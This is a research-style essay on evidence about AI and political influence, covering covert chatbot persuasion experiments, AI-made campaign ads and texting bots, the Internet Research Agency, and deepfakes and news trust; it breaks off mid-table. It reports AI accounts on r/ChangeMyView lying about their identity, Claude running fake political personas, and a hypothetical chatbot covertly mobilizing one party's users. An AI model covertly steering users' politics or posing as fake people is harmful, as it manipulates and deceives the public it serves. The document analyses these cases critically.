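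A bigger gap for the mobilization claim is that the researchers measured only opinions, and nobody has yet run the eight-week test with turnout as the outcome. Opinions and signatures diverged widely in the petition experiment, so a weak covert effect on opinion does not settle whether a chatbot could covertly get people to act. Asking a sympathizer when they plan to vote takes far fewer than 54 words and doesn't require changing their mind. A chatbot could ask only users who favor one party, and each reply would look like ordinary helpfulness.

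### How often people talk politics with chatbots

Covert persuasion depends on how often users give a chatbot an opening. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last full week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections or voting came up in 0.51%, and in 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms.

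Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined a much larger collection of 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Zu defined politics broadly, including questions about how a welfare benefit works and complaints to government agencies. Most of the political requests were practical. People asked the chatbot for information, or to draft a text or process a document, far more often than they stated an opinion.

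These conversations come from people who agreed to publish them, tried out models on a comparison site, or shared a link, so 3.9% is not an estimate for all users. It is still close to Anthropic's figure, although the two are based on different years, users and definitions.

An assistant that brings up a topic in a small share of conversations can still reach a larger share of its users. In the eight-week experiment, the covert assistant mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of conversations, but the average participant had about 65 conversations, and six in ten participants saw at least one mention. About nine in ten would have if the mentions had been spread evenly, but some users kept returning to subjects that invited the argument and others never raised them. Talk about elections is probably at least as concentrated among certain users. The people who bring up politics tend to be the most politically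 engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

That makes covert persuasion harder, but not necessarily covert mobilization, which relies more on people who already care. Users also become more willing to take sides at certain moments. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election. Americans didn't bring politics to chatbots much more often afterwards, but when they did, they were more likely to express an opinion, and their language was more emotional and more ideologically extreme. Users in other countries showed no such change. The voting was over by then, but the result suggests that opportunities for political argument may cluster around dramatic events, which a study of a few quiet summer weeks would miss.

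Little of this looks like withdrawal from politics either. Someone who asks a chatbot about recipes and never about Congress may already have ignored politics for years. And someone who asks for help with a complaint to a government agency is taking a small political action that they might not have attempted without a chatbot.

### AI-made ads in the midterms

In 2026, campaigns also paid to spread messages made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), published in early September, counted at least 164 political ads generated or enhanced with AI tools. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that known spending had reached $137 million by late October. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no notice of their AI content.

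Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the latest figure at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle. That ratio is less dramatic than it sounds because it implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000. All these totals are minimums because they exclude ads that nobody recognizes as AI-made.

Groups affiliated with the Republican Party made 90% of the ads, and the party then lost badly. James Talarico, a Democrat whom opponents had deepfaked more than almost any other candidate, won a Senate seat in Texas. The natural conclusion is the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The Republican strategists in the story said campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

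But a lost election does not show that an ad had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, or by less if they annoyed voters and so helped him. We also don't know how a conventional ad would have done with the same money. That comparison matters because a campaign that makes its video with AI would usually have bought airtime for some video anyway.

The ads are also a poor test of what the chatbot experiments found, because an AI-made video can't answer a viewer's objection or supply another fact on request, as a chatbot can. AI may have made these ads cheaper or more lurid, but no more persuasive than ads made by a human editor.

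### Campaign chatbots that text voters

Text messaging comes closer to the experiments, because the AI holds a conversation. A campaign gives a language model its approved material and a list of voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but he used the bots as one more way to make voters feel heard.

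Few voters reply to campaign bots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even that may overstate their engagement, because an hour of texting can involve only a few minutes of attention.

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells the service, gave NPR a higher reply rate. He said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements can be true if the firm texted each voter roughly four to twelve times, in which case the higher reply rate comes partly from repeated texting.

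Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 (1.7%) reply, and 170 to 340 of those have a long conversation. If each long conversation were as effective as the overt one about UBI, which moved 21% of people, the campaign would gain 36 to 71 supporters. Even if it persuaded 21% of everyone who replied, it would gain only 357, less than 0.4% of its list. Real candidates would probably do worse, since people have firmer views on parties than on UBI.

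This is a small return, though texts are cheap and some races are very close. The bots might be more useful for mobilizing sympathizers, because voters who answer a campaign's text are probably friendlier to it than those who don't. But a campaign can't tell from reply rates whether anyone who texted with a bot went on to vote. It could find out by leaving a random tenth of its list untexted and comparing the two groups' turnout in public records.

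People ignored campaign texts long before language models wrote them, and not replying to one is not the same as giving up on politics. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even with an AI offering good information she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that". Her reaction resembles Ovadya's 2018 scenario of an overloaded inbox. But unanswered texts would support the withdrawal claim only if reply rates fell as AI texts spread and the same people also lost interest in news or voting.

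### The argument from missing persuasion

Tadepalli draws a much stronger conclusion from the midterms. He argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, some campaign or intelligence agency would have produced visible results with it by now, and none has. Besides the ads and the texts, he points to foreign influence operations that hardly anyone noticed, and to hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but offers no measurement of their effect.

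He considers the polls his strongest evidence. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, so if it had worked, they should have gained votes late in the race and done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Tadepalli attributes about 90% of the spending to Republicans, but Deck's 90% figure is a share of the ads, not of the spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's September count found that most of the money was also pro-Republican, so his premise still holds, though less precisely.

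The timing is a more serious problem, because Tadepalli's test can detect only persuasion that happened after the last poll interviews. He takes the $187 million from a count that the Wesleyan Media Project published on October 29, five days before the election, so campaigns had already spent that money while pollsters were still working. If an AI-made ad won over a voter in September, that voter would have told an October pollster about the new preference, and the ad would not have added to the polling error.

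Even late persuasion would be hard to detect, because a polling error combines everything the pollsters missed. They may have reached too few Democrats, misjudged who would turn out, or stopped before undecided voters made up their minds. If AI messages gave Republicans one extra point in the final days and all the other errors understated Democrats by five, Democrats would have beaten the polls by four points. The polling error would have been the same if the messages had no effect and the other errors came to four points, or if the messages backfired by one point and the other errors came to three.

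The polls are evidence against a very large effect, such as a ten-point late swing to the party with the most AI ads. But an effect as small as that of an ordinary political ad would be too small to detect with a four-point error. A better test would compare similar districts with and without heavy AI advertising, or show the ads to randomly chosen households.

Tadepalli argues that the gap exists because persuaders outside a study must first get people to listen. That explanation is sounder than his use of the polls. The eight-week experiment, published shortly after his essay, is better evidence for his view than the election results could be.

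In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) draws more cautious conclusions than Tadepalli from much the same evidence. Linch defines persuasion more broadly, including building relationships, capturing attention and lying, and finds it surprisingly hard to know how good current systems are at it. Linch's best guess is that they fall somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales. Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, but with moderate uncertainty, whereas Tadepalli's answer is an unqualified no.

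The caution seems right, partly because the tools are so new. Convos, another company that sells AI texting, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026. Weak results in 2026 may reflect inexperience as much as any limit on what AI can do. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch still places AI's persuasive ability well within the human range but considers it reasonably likely to exceed that of the best human persuaders soon.

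Linch also describes a case that Tadepalli leaves out. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts used GPT-4o and changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own tests, in which contractors rated written arguments.

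Some of the AI accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. They manipulated real people who did not know they were in a study, and it seems to have worked. This still fits Tadepalli's explanation, because everyone who posts on that forum has asked for an argument. If covert AI persuasion is already working in politics, it is more likely to turn up where people look for someone to change or settle their minds than in an ad or an unwanted text.

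## Campaigns that mobilize some voters and keep others at home

Tadepalli looked for AI's influence on the midterms in votes that changed sides. But a campaign can win without changing any votes if more of its supporters turn out and more of its opponents stay home, as in the example of 1,000 voters. People tried this long before chatbots existed, so the evidence about it, which includes an experiment on two million voters, is better than the evidence about most AI risks. It shows that one manipulator can want some people to act and others not to, but it gives much less reason to think that manipulators often achieve either.

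### What the Internet Research Agency asked of each audience

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was an organization in St. Petersburg whose staff posed as ordinary people on social media. By July 2016 its American department had more than 80 employees, who ran pages and accounts for invented Christians, Texans, Muslims and Black activists. In *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agency worked at the Kremlin's direction to hurt Hillary Clinton's chances and help Donald Trump's.

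In *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues analyzed the data that Facebook, Twitter and Google had given the committee. They found that the agency's accounts urged conservatives to support Trump but told other groups to boycott the election, abstain from voting for Clinton, or expect nothing from politics. Some posts gave African Americans false instructions on how to vote.

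| Audience | Main political message | Facebook and Instagram ads | Times shown (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American politics and culture | Boycott the election | 841 | 13.6 | $11,400 |
| Black identity and nationalism | Boycott the election | 246 | 2.2 | $8,800 |
| Conservative politics and culture | Vote for Trump | 166 | 2.9 | $15,400 |
| LGBT rights and social liberalism | Distrust the political system | 70 | 1.0 | $5,400 |
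| Latin American culture | Distrust the political system | 143 | 4.7 | $1,800 |

The ads mostly led people to the agency's pages, which carried these messages. The ads ran from 2015 to 2017, so the table includes some that ran after the election, when the pages for Mexican Americans became more active.

Facebook sells advertising by auction. The agency paid about six times as much to show an ad to conservatives as to the largest Black audience, evidently because other advertisers were bidding less for Black users' attention. If other advertisers neglect a group, a manipulator who wants its members to stay home may therefore be able to reach them cheaply.

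But advertising was a small part of the operation. The agency spent about $100,000 on ads over two years, while its running costs were about $1.25 million a month. It also published more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, which were free to post.

### How investigators inferred the aim

Investigators relied on the platforms to identify the agency's accounts, so they could not study any the platforms missed. There is good evidence that a single sender ran the accounts they did have. Howard and colleagues found that teams posing as liberals and teams posing as conservatives had worked from the same internet address. US prosecutors also obtained internal instructions for employees to criticize Clinton and the other candidates, but not Bernie Sanders or Trump, because "we support them".

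The Senate Intelligence Committee also drew on a study of the Facebook ads by Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin. Kim found three tactics for lowering Clinton's vote: calls to boycott the election, promotion of a third candidate, and attacks on Clinton. All were aimed at nonwhite or likely Clinton voters, and Kim found no comparable effort aimed at the right. This imbalance is strong evidence of an intent to lower Clinton's vote, since an agency that only wanted discord, or only wanted Americans to give up on elections, would have had no reason to spare conservatives.

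Counts of posts are weaker evidence. Only 6% of the agency's tweets, 7% of its Facebook posts and 18% of its Instagram posts named Clinton or Trump. The committee argued that the accounts first won people's trust with harmless material and then introduced political messages. For example, a page called "Army of Jesus" had more than 216,000 followers and posted mostly religious encouragement. Then, a week before the election, it posted that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. The committee's account is plausible, but the same reasoning could make almost any harmless post look like part of an election plot, so the internal instructions are more convincing evidence.

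The agency did not want Black Americans to be passive in general. Its page "Blacktivist" drew 11.2 million reactions, comments and shares, and its staff persuaded some people to sign petitions or teach self-defense classes. According to Howard and colleagues, the messages tried to steer Black voters' political energy away from established institutions. Someone who followed this advice would have protested more but stayed home on election day. A researcher would therefore have recorded withdrawal or mobilization depending on whether they measured only turnout or only petitions.

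The agency also organized rallies, some with help from Trump campaign workers who thought they were dealing with fellow Americans. In May 2016 two of its Facebook groups, "Heart of Texas" and "United Muslims of America", arranged opposing protests on the same street in Texas. These cases establish that a foreign operation can get some people to act, but not how many of those people would have gone to a similar protest anyway.

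### Who saw the posts and whether they changed

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect on voters. The researchers used a survey that questioned 1,496 Americans several times between April 2016 and the election, and collected the tweets posted by every account those people followed. The tweets showed what could have appeared in each person's feed, but not what the person read.

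The researchers estimated that the campaign could have reached 32 million Americans on Twitter, based on the share of respondents with at least one Russian post in their feed. Most of them would have seen very little of it. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organizations. Most respondents received far fewer than 4, because 1% of respondents received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

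Exposure had no detectable relationship with changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their vote. The typical relationship with issue positions was about 0.05 standard deviations. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is not very strict, since the fact-giving chatbot moved support for a petition by the same amount.

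The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's share of the vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Michigan and Pennsylvania by less, so these figures alone don't rule out an effect large enough to decide those states. A decisive effect on Twitter users is unlikely, though, because most of the posts went to people who already supported Trump.

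But the same pattern makes the study a poor test of demobilization. One percent of the sample is 15 people, and the heaviest recipients were mainly strong Republicans, who the agency wanted to vote. The sample included few heavily exposed Democrats, and Eady and colleagues counted staying home only as part of a broader measure that also included switching candidates and voting for a third party. Their result is good evidence that the tweets did little to win over Republicans, but much weaker evidence about whether "Blacktivist", on Facebook and Instagram, kept anyone from voting.

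Black turnout did fall, from about 67% in 2012 to about 60% in 2016, according to the Census Bureau's survey. But Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and that alone might explain the fall. To find out whether the pages contributed, a researcher would need to know which Black voters saw them and compare their turnout with that of similar people who did not.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. If people conclude that foreign posts decided an election, they may trust the next result less. That would be epistemic harm even if no post changed a vote, and journalists and politicians would have spread the harm by exaggerating the agency's success.

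### Attack ads as a test of the withdrawal claim

Political scientists began testing a version of the withdrawal claim in the 1990s, when they studied whether seeing many attack ads on television makes people give up on voting.

Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994), in *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, showed people campaign ads that differed in tone but otherwise had the same pictures and sound. Negative ads lowered the share who intended to vote by about 5 points. They also made viewers more cynical about politicians and less confident in their own ability to influence government.

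Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) then looked at the 34 US Senate races of 1992 and reported average turnout of 57% in positive campaigns, 52.4% in mixed ones and 49.7% in negative ones. After they adjusted for other differences between the races, the gap between positive and negative campaigns was 4.5 points. Among people who voted for president, 6% also left the Senate question blank after a negative campaign, compared with 3.3% after a positive one.

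The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it first appears. One method measured whether people intended to vote rather than whether they did, and the other compared states that differed in more than their ads. The 12 states with positive campaigns included Alaska, Vermont and the Dakotas and held only 13% of the country's voting-age population, while the states with negative campaigns included California, New York and Pennsylvania. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measure.

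Ansolabehere and Iyengar suggested three reasons why attacks might keep people at home. Attacks could discourage supporters of the candidate under attack, who may find it easier to stay home than to switch sides. They could also put voters off both candidates, or undermine the belief that elections are fair and voting is a duty. People who stayed home for either of the last two reasons would be withdrawing in the way Wehsener imagined. Discouraging one candidate's supporters is demobilization, which a campaign can use against an opponent because only one side loses votes.

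They expected advertising to bring party loyalists back to their usual side and make independents apathetic, dividing the country into "loyalists and apathetics". This is close to holding both claims at once, a quarter of a century before anyone made them about chatbots.

Other researchers soon disputed the result. Some found higher turnout where campaigns were more negative, and others found no relationship. In 1999 the original team answered its critics with new data and concluded that attack ads do demobilize voters. FORRT's *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this reply as a successful replication, but a team's confirmation of its own finding is weaker support than an independent replication.

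*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined the results of 111 studies and found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning lowers turnout. It did find that negative campaigning slightly reduces trust in government and people's sense that they can influence it. The withdrawal claim depends on people becoming more cynical and then ceasing to take part, and these results support only the first step.

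Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argued that the average hid an effect that depends on timing. Before people have chosen a candidate, criticism helps them tell the candidates apart. Once they have chosen, criticism of their own candidate may leave them with nobody they want to vote for, while criticism of the other candidate gives them no reason to stay home. Using data on US presidential elections, she found that negativity lowered turnout only when people saw it after choosing a candidate and it attacked that candidate.

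If she is right, a campaign that wants to keep opponents at home should find people who have settled on the other candidate and criticize that candidate to them late in the race, rather than spread pessimism about politics in general. Targeted advertising makes this easier than television did, because the campaign's own supporters need not see the attack.

### The two-million-voter experiment

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest anyone has come to testing such a campaign. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It chose voters who seemed to follow politics little and whom a statistical model placed between 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale of support for Trump. Before the campaign began, it randomly assigned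 some of them not to receive its ads.

The researchers used public voting records to compare the turnout of 1.71 million people assigned to receive the ads with that of 288,000 people assigned not to receive them. The campaign aimed an average of 754 ad views at each person it reached. That volume answers a common objection to advertising experiments, that one more ad in a noisy election is too little to have a visible effect.

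| Group | Effect on turnout (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Biden leaners (Trump score 30 to 40) | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Trump leaners (Trump score 60 to 70) | −0.3 | 0.3 |

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and an estimate should be about twice as large as its standard error before anyone relies on it. The rise among Biden leaners just meets this threshold. The fall among Trump leaners doesn't, so the experiment does not establish by itself that the ads kept anyone at home. It does support the 0.7-point difference between the two groups, which would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if the ads affected both groups equally.

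This is the same pattern as in the 1,000-voter example, but about a tenth as large. It also counts against the idea that attacks put everyone off politics. Most of the early ads attacked Trump, and if they had made people disgusted with politics in general, turnout should have fallen among Biden leaners too.

Acronym was trying to persuade voters, not to keep Trump's supporters from voting. Aggarwal and colleagues think some Trump leaners may have abstained because their opinion of him had fallen so far, or simply because they had lost enthusiasm. Voting records show who voted but not for whom, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

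There are also reasons for caution about the 0.7-point figure. The researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats and Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72% of the sample. They switched to the Trump score after seeing data on early voting but before seeing final turnout. The gap between Biden and Trump leaners was widest in early voting, at 1.0 point, and was slightly reversed among people who voted in person. Acronym had also lost some of its records, which left the researchers with a subset that included nobody over 55.

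Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the original data in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* and reproduced the finding that the campaign raised turnout among some voters and lowered it among others. When they used a different statistical method, a causal forest, they also found a significant average effect on turnout, so the original near-zero average is less secure. They attribute the difference to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings.

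Even at face value, the effect was expensive. The *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* gives the number of eligible voters as 3.32 million, so the cost was about $2.68 per voter. Suppose Acronym had spent that much on each of 100,000 Biden leaners and 100,000 Trump leaners. It would have added 400 votes in the first group and prevented 300 in the second. If all these people would have voted the way they leaned, Biden's margin would have grown by 700 votes for $536,000, or about $770 per vote.

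Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's Facebook ads, which they put at $150,000, could not plausibly have decided the 2016 election through turnout. This is convincing for the ads. The IRA's ads appeared on screens about 34 million times, while Acronym's would have appeared about 1.5 billion times if its average of 754 per person holds for everyone it reached. But most of the IRA's audience came from free posts, which people may also have trusted more because they seemed to come from someone like themselves. The experiment did not test such posts.

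### Propaganda that changes the subject

A government that fears protest may only need to get its citizens talking about something else. It does not have to win an argument or make them cynical. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found evidence of this approach in leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China.

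Journalists and scholars had long believed that the Chinese government hired people to argue with its critics online, for a rumored 50 Chinese cents a post. The emails contained 43,757 such posts. Government employees wrote almost all of them, and there was no sign that anyone had received 50 cents. In a random sample of 200 that the researchers read, none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, tributes to revolutionary martyrs and expressions of gratitude.

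Employees may have reported only their cheerful posts to the office, so the researchers collected everything the same people's accounts had published on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Cheerleading made up a smaller share of these posts (51%), but argument still made up only 6%. The researchers then extended their method to the rest of the country and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

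They infer the purpose from the timing. The posts came in bursts, some of which followed events that might have brought people onto the streets. On the day of riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the office reported producing hundreds of posts about local economic development and Xi Jinping's "China Dream". It also instructed employees to guide public opinion during "emergency events".

The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker for some bursts than for others. The largest, more than 18,000 posts, praised fallen heroes around Tomb Sweeping Day. King and colleagues point out that protest has often occurred on that holiday, but an official who only wanted to mark a day for honoring the dead would have ordered much the same posts. The researchers studied the writers and their posts but not the effect on readers, so the emails do not show that the posts made any riot or protest smaller.

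If distraction works, it leads to the inaction that the withdrawal claim predicts, but for a different reason. Ovadya and Wehsener expected people to stop acting because they no longer knew what to believe. A reader of these posts could trust every source as much as before, and feel more patriotic, yet never join a protest because the subject did not come up. A survey of trust would not detect this effect.

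Generative AI makes the method cheaper and harder to detect. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Many had expected a wave of deepfakes, realistic fakes that show candidates doing or saying things they never did, but saw few. Taiwan's fact-checkers and officials worried more about networks that promoted some stories and buried others.

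Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, compared this to an attack that crashes a website by flooding it with requests. After the English version of a government alert about a satellite wrongly mentioned a missile, many differently worded posts about it appeared very quickly. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice when hundreds of accounts post the same caption, so operators ask ChatGPT for variations. People in India still do much of the posting because their labor is cheap.

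Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake varied messages of this kind than identical copies for a real consensus. The experiment measured an effect on belief, but not on voting or protest. The interviews are useful evidence about tactics but weak evidence about effects, because people who sell propaganda and people who fight it both have little reason to call it useless.

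### Cloned voices and fake withdrawals

The New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024, which imitated Biden, are the best-known attempt to use AI to keep voters at home. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning them but said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

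The message asked Democrats not to vote, whatever Kramer's motive was. The state attorney general estimated that it reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people. Its effect on turnout is unknown. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but we can't tell from that how many people stayed home. Investigators could get a rough answer by matching the numbers called with public voting records and comparing turnout among those people with turnout among similar voters who received no call.

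Faking a candidate's withdrawal is a simpler way to seek the same result. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake television news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was leaving the race. She had not withdrawn, and she won with about 63% of the valid vote. Anyone who believed the video would have had good reason to stay home or choose someone else, without becoming cynical about politics. Correcting one false fact would have been enough to bring that voter back, but it would not be enough for someone who has lost faith in elections. The danger is greatest in the last hours before a vote, when a correction may arrive too late.

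### Influence operations run by AI

AI has also begun to do work that the IRA's employees did. *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Interactions measure reach, and Anthropic had no measure of whether anyone's opinion or behavior changed.

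In 2025, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported on a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. It named the operation PRISONBREAK. While Israel was bombing Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, the network posted a video of the strike that was probably AI-generated and called on people to go there and free the prisoners. The researchers thought the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or contractor. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, but engagement from real users appeared limited, and the report does not link the posts to any crowd at the prison.

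Both operations still had people in charge. So far, AI has mainly reduced the labor that an operation needs. The IRA had to hire and train dozens of people who could pass for Americans, and the Zhanggong office relied on employees from more than 200 government agencies. A small team can now write for many audiences in several languages and give supporters and opponents opposite instructions. The team still has to get those audiences to notice, and most of the IRA's tweets reached people who already agreed with them.

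## Fake images, doubt and the readers of a German newspaper

The withdrawal claim doesn't depend on a propagandist. If enough convincing fakes circulate, people may notice that they can't spot them and begin to doubt real pictures too. They would then trust the news less and eventually stop following it. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before. People often can't tell AI-made pictures from real ones, and many take real ones for fakes. Reminding them of this lowers their trust in news a little. But in the best experiment on whether they then stop following the news, readers who had just struggled to spot AI-made pictures visited their newspaper more often.

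### Doubting real pictures

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a site written by academics. Some saw it with the original agency photograph and others with a close copy made with AI. Of those who saw the photograph without a credit, 47% said it was AI-generated, compared with 46% for the AI copy without a label, so people's answers did not show which picture they had seen. The 47% probably overstates how much people doubt pictures in daily life, because the question mentioned AI and offered no "unsure" option.

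Participants could also sign up for the site's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% did so in every group, so the AI picture made no clear difference on average. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated signed up about 10 percentage points less often, even when it was real. This fits the withdrawal claim, but the researchers could not assign this belief at random. They also asked about the picture only after people had decided on the newsletter, and someone who disliked the article may have been more likely to say its picture was fake.

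Fake video may leave people unsure more often than it fools them. Communication researchers Vaccari and Chadwick describe a spiral in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*: fabrications make people uncertain, uncertainty makes them distrustful, and distrust makes them cynical and careless about what they share. Their evidence is a 2020 experiment with 2,005 people in the UK. It used a BuzzFeed video in which an AI-made Barack Obama insults Donald Trump before a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele doing the voice. Some people watched the whole video, while others saw a clip of 4 or 26 seconds that ended before Peele appeared.

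All of them then answered a question about whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. People who saw a clip were more likely than people who saw the whole video to say they didn't know, but not detectably more likely to say yes. People who said they didn't know also trusted news on social media less.

This is weaker support for the spiral than it first appears. The full video ended by telling viewers the right answer, and no control group watched nothing, so the clips may have created doubt or the ending may have removed doubt that people already had. The link between uncertainty and trust is a correlation. The spiral also ends in careless sharing, which is a harm but hardly a form of withdrawal.

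### The picture quiz

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tracked what people read. They worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, which employs one of the four researchers. Between February 25 and March 9, 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers. The researchers could match about 6,000 of them to records of their visits and subscriptions.

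A random half of the participants saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether the left one, the right one, both or neither was AI-made. The comparison group saw similar pairs, all real, and had to say which countries they were taken in. The AI questions were very hard. Participants got 28% of them right, when guessing would give 25%, and only about 200 of some 8,500 people got all three. The comparison group got 88% of its questions right.

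| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz | Size in everyday terms |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about disinformation | +0.3 standard deviations | Up 0.22 points from about 5.5, on a scale from 0 to 6 |
| Trust in news, average of six sources | −0.1 standard deviations | Down 0.04 points, on a scale with a maximum of 3 |
| Daily visits to SZ, first three days | +2.5% | One extra visit for every three readers over the three days |
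| Subscribers still paying after five months | +1.1 percentage points | About 90 cancellations instead of 125, among some 3,080 subscribers in each group |

The quiz made people more worried and slightly less trusting, as the withdrawal claim predicts, but they then read more. They did not say they would pay more for news.

Trust fell for every source the researchers asked about. In the July 2026 version of their study, Campante and colleagues report that trust in SZ fell by 0.02 points from 2.91 out of 3, while trust in Instagram and in the tabloid Bild each fell by 0.05 points from about 0.8. This looks more like general skepticism than better judgment about whom to trust, but it was mild. These readers still trusted SZ and Germany's public broadcasters far more than Bild or social media.

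The researchers checked several other explanations for the extra visits, such as that failing a quiz simply annoyed or amused people into coming back. The extra visits did not come through social media, and readers did not click on more articles about AI. In the comparison group, people who found their quiz hard visited no more often than people who found it easy.

The timing is harder to explain. After the first five days, the increase in visits was too small to distinguish from chance. Another survey in February 2026, of a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern or trust. Yet the gap in subscriptions grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months to 1.2 after five. A brief scare could leave a lasting gap, because someone who decides not to cancel in March may stay for years, but it is less clear why the gap would keep growing. The growth amounts to only about two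 dozen subscribers, so it may be due to chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that worried readers did not leave than that worry keeps them subscribed for months.

### Why fakes might help a trusted newspaper

Campante had the idea for the experiment while reading about deepfakes before the 2024 US election. He told Nieman Lab, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, that trustworthiness should become valuable if it becomes scarce.

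The researchers built a simple model of this. Readers want accurate information, and each outlet gives them a signal with some error in it. Demand for an outlet falls as the variance of its error rises, which measures how far its reports tend to stray from the truth. Generative AI would add the same amount, Δ, to every outlet's variance, but a trustworthy outlet can check its material and let through only a fraction of that, αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Its reports still become less accurate, so readers are right to trust them a little less. But other sources lose more accuracy, so a sufficiently trustworthy outlet gains readers.

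Suppose a reader combines one newspaper with one social media feed and weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, the standard statistical rule for independent sources. The numbers are invented, with Δ set at 4.

| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
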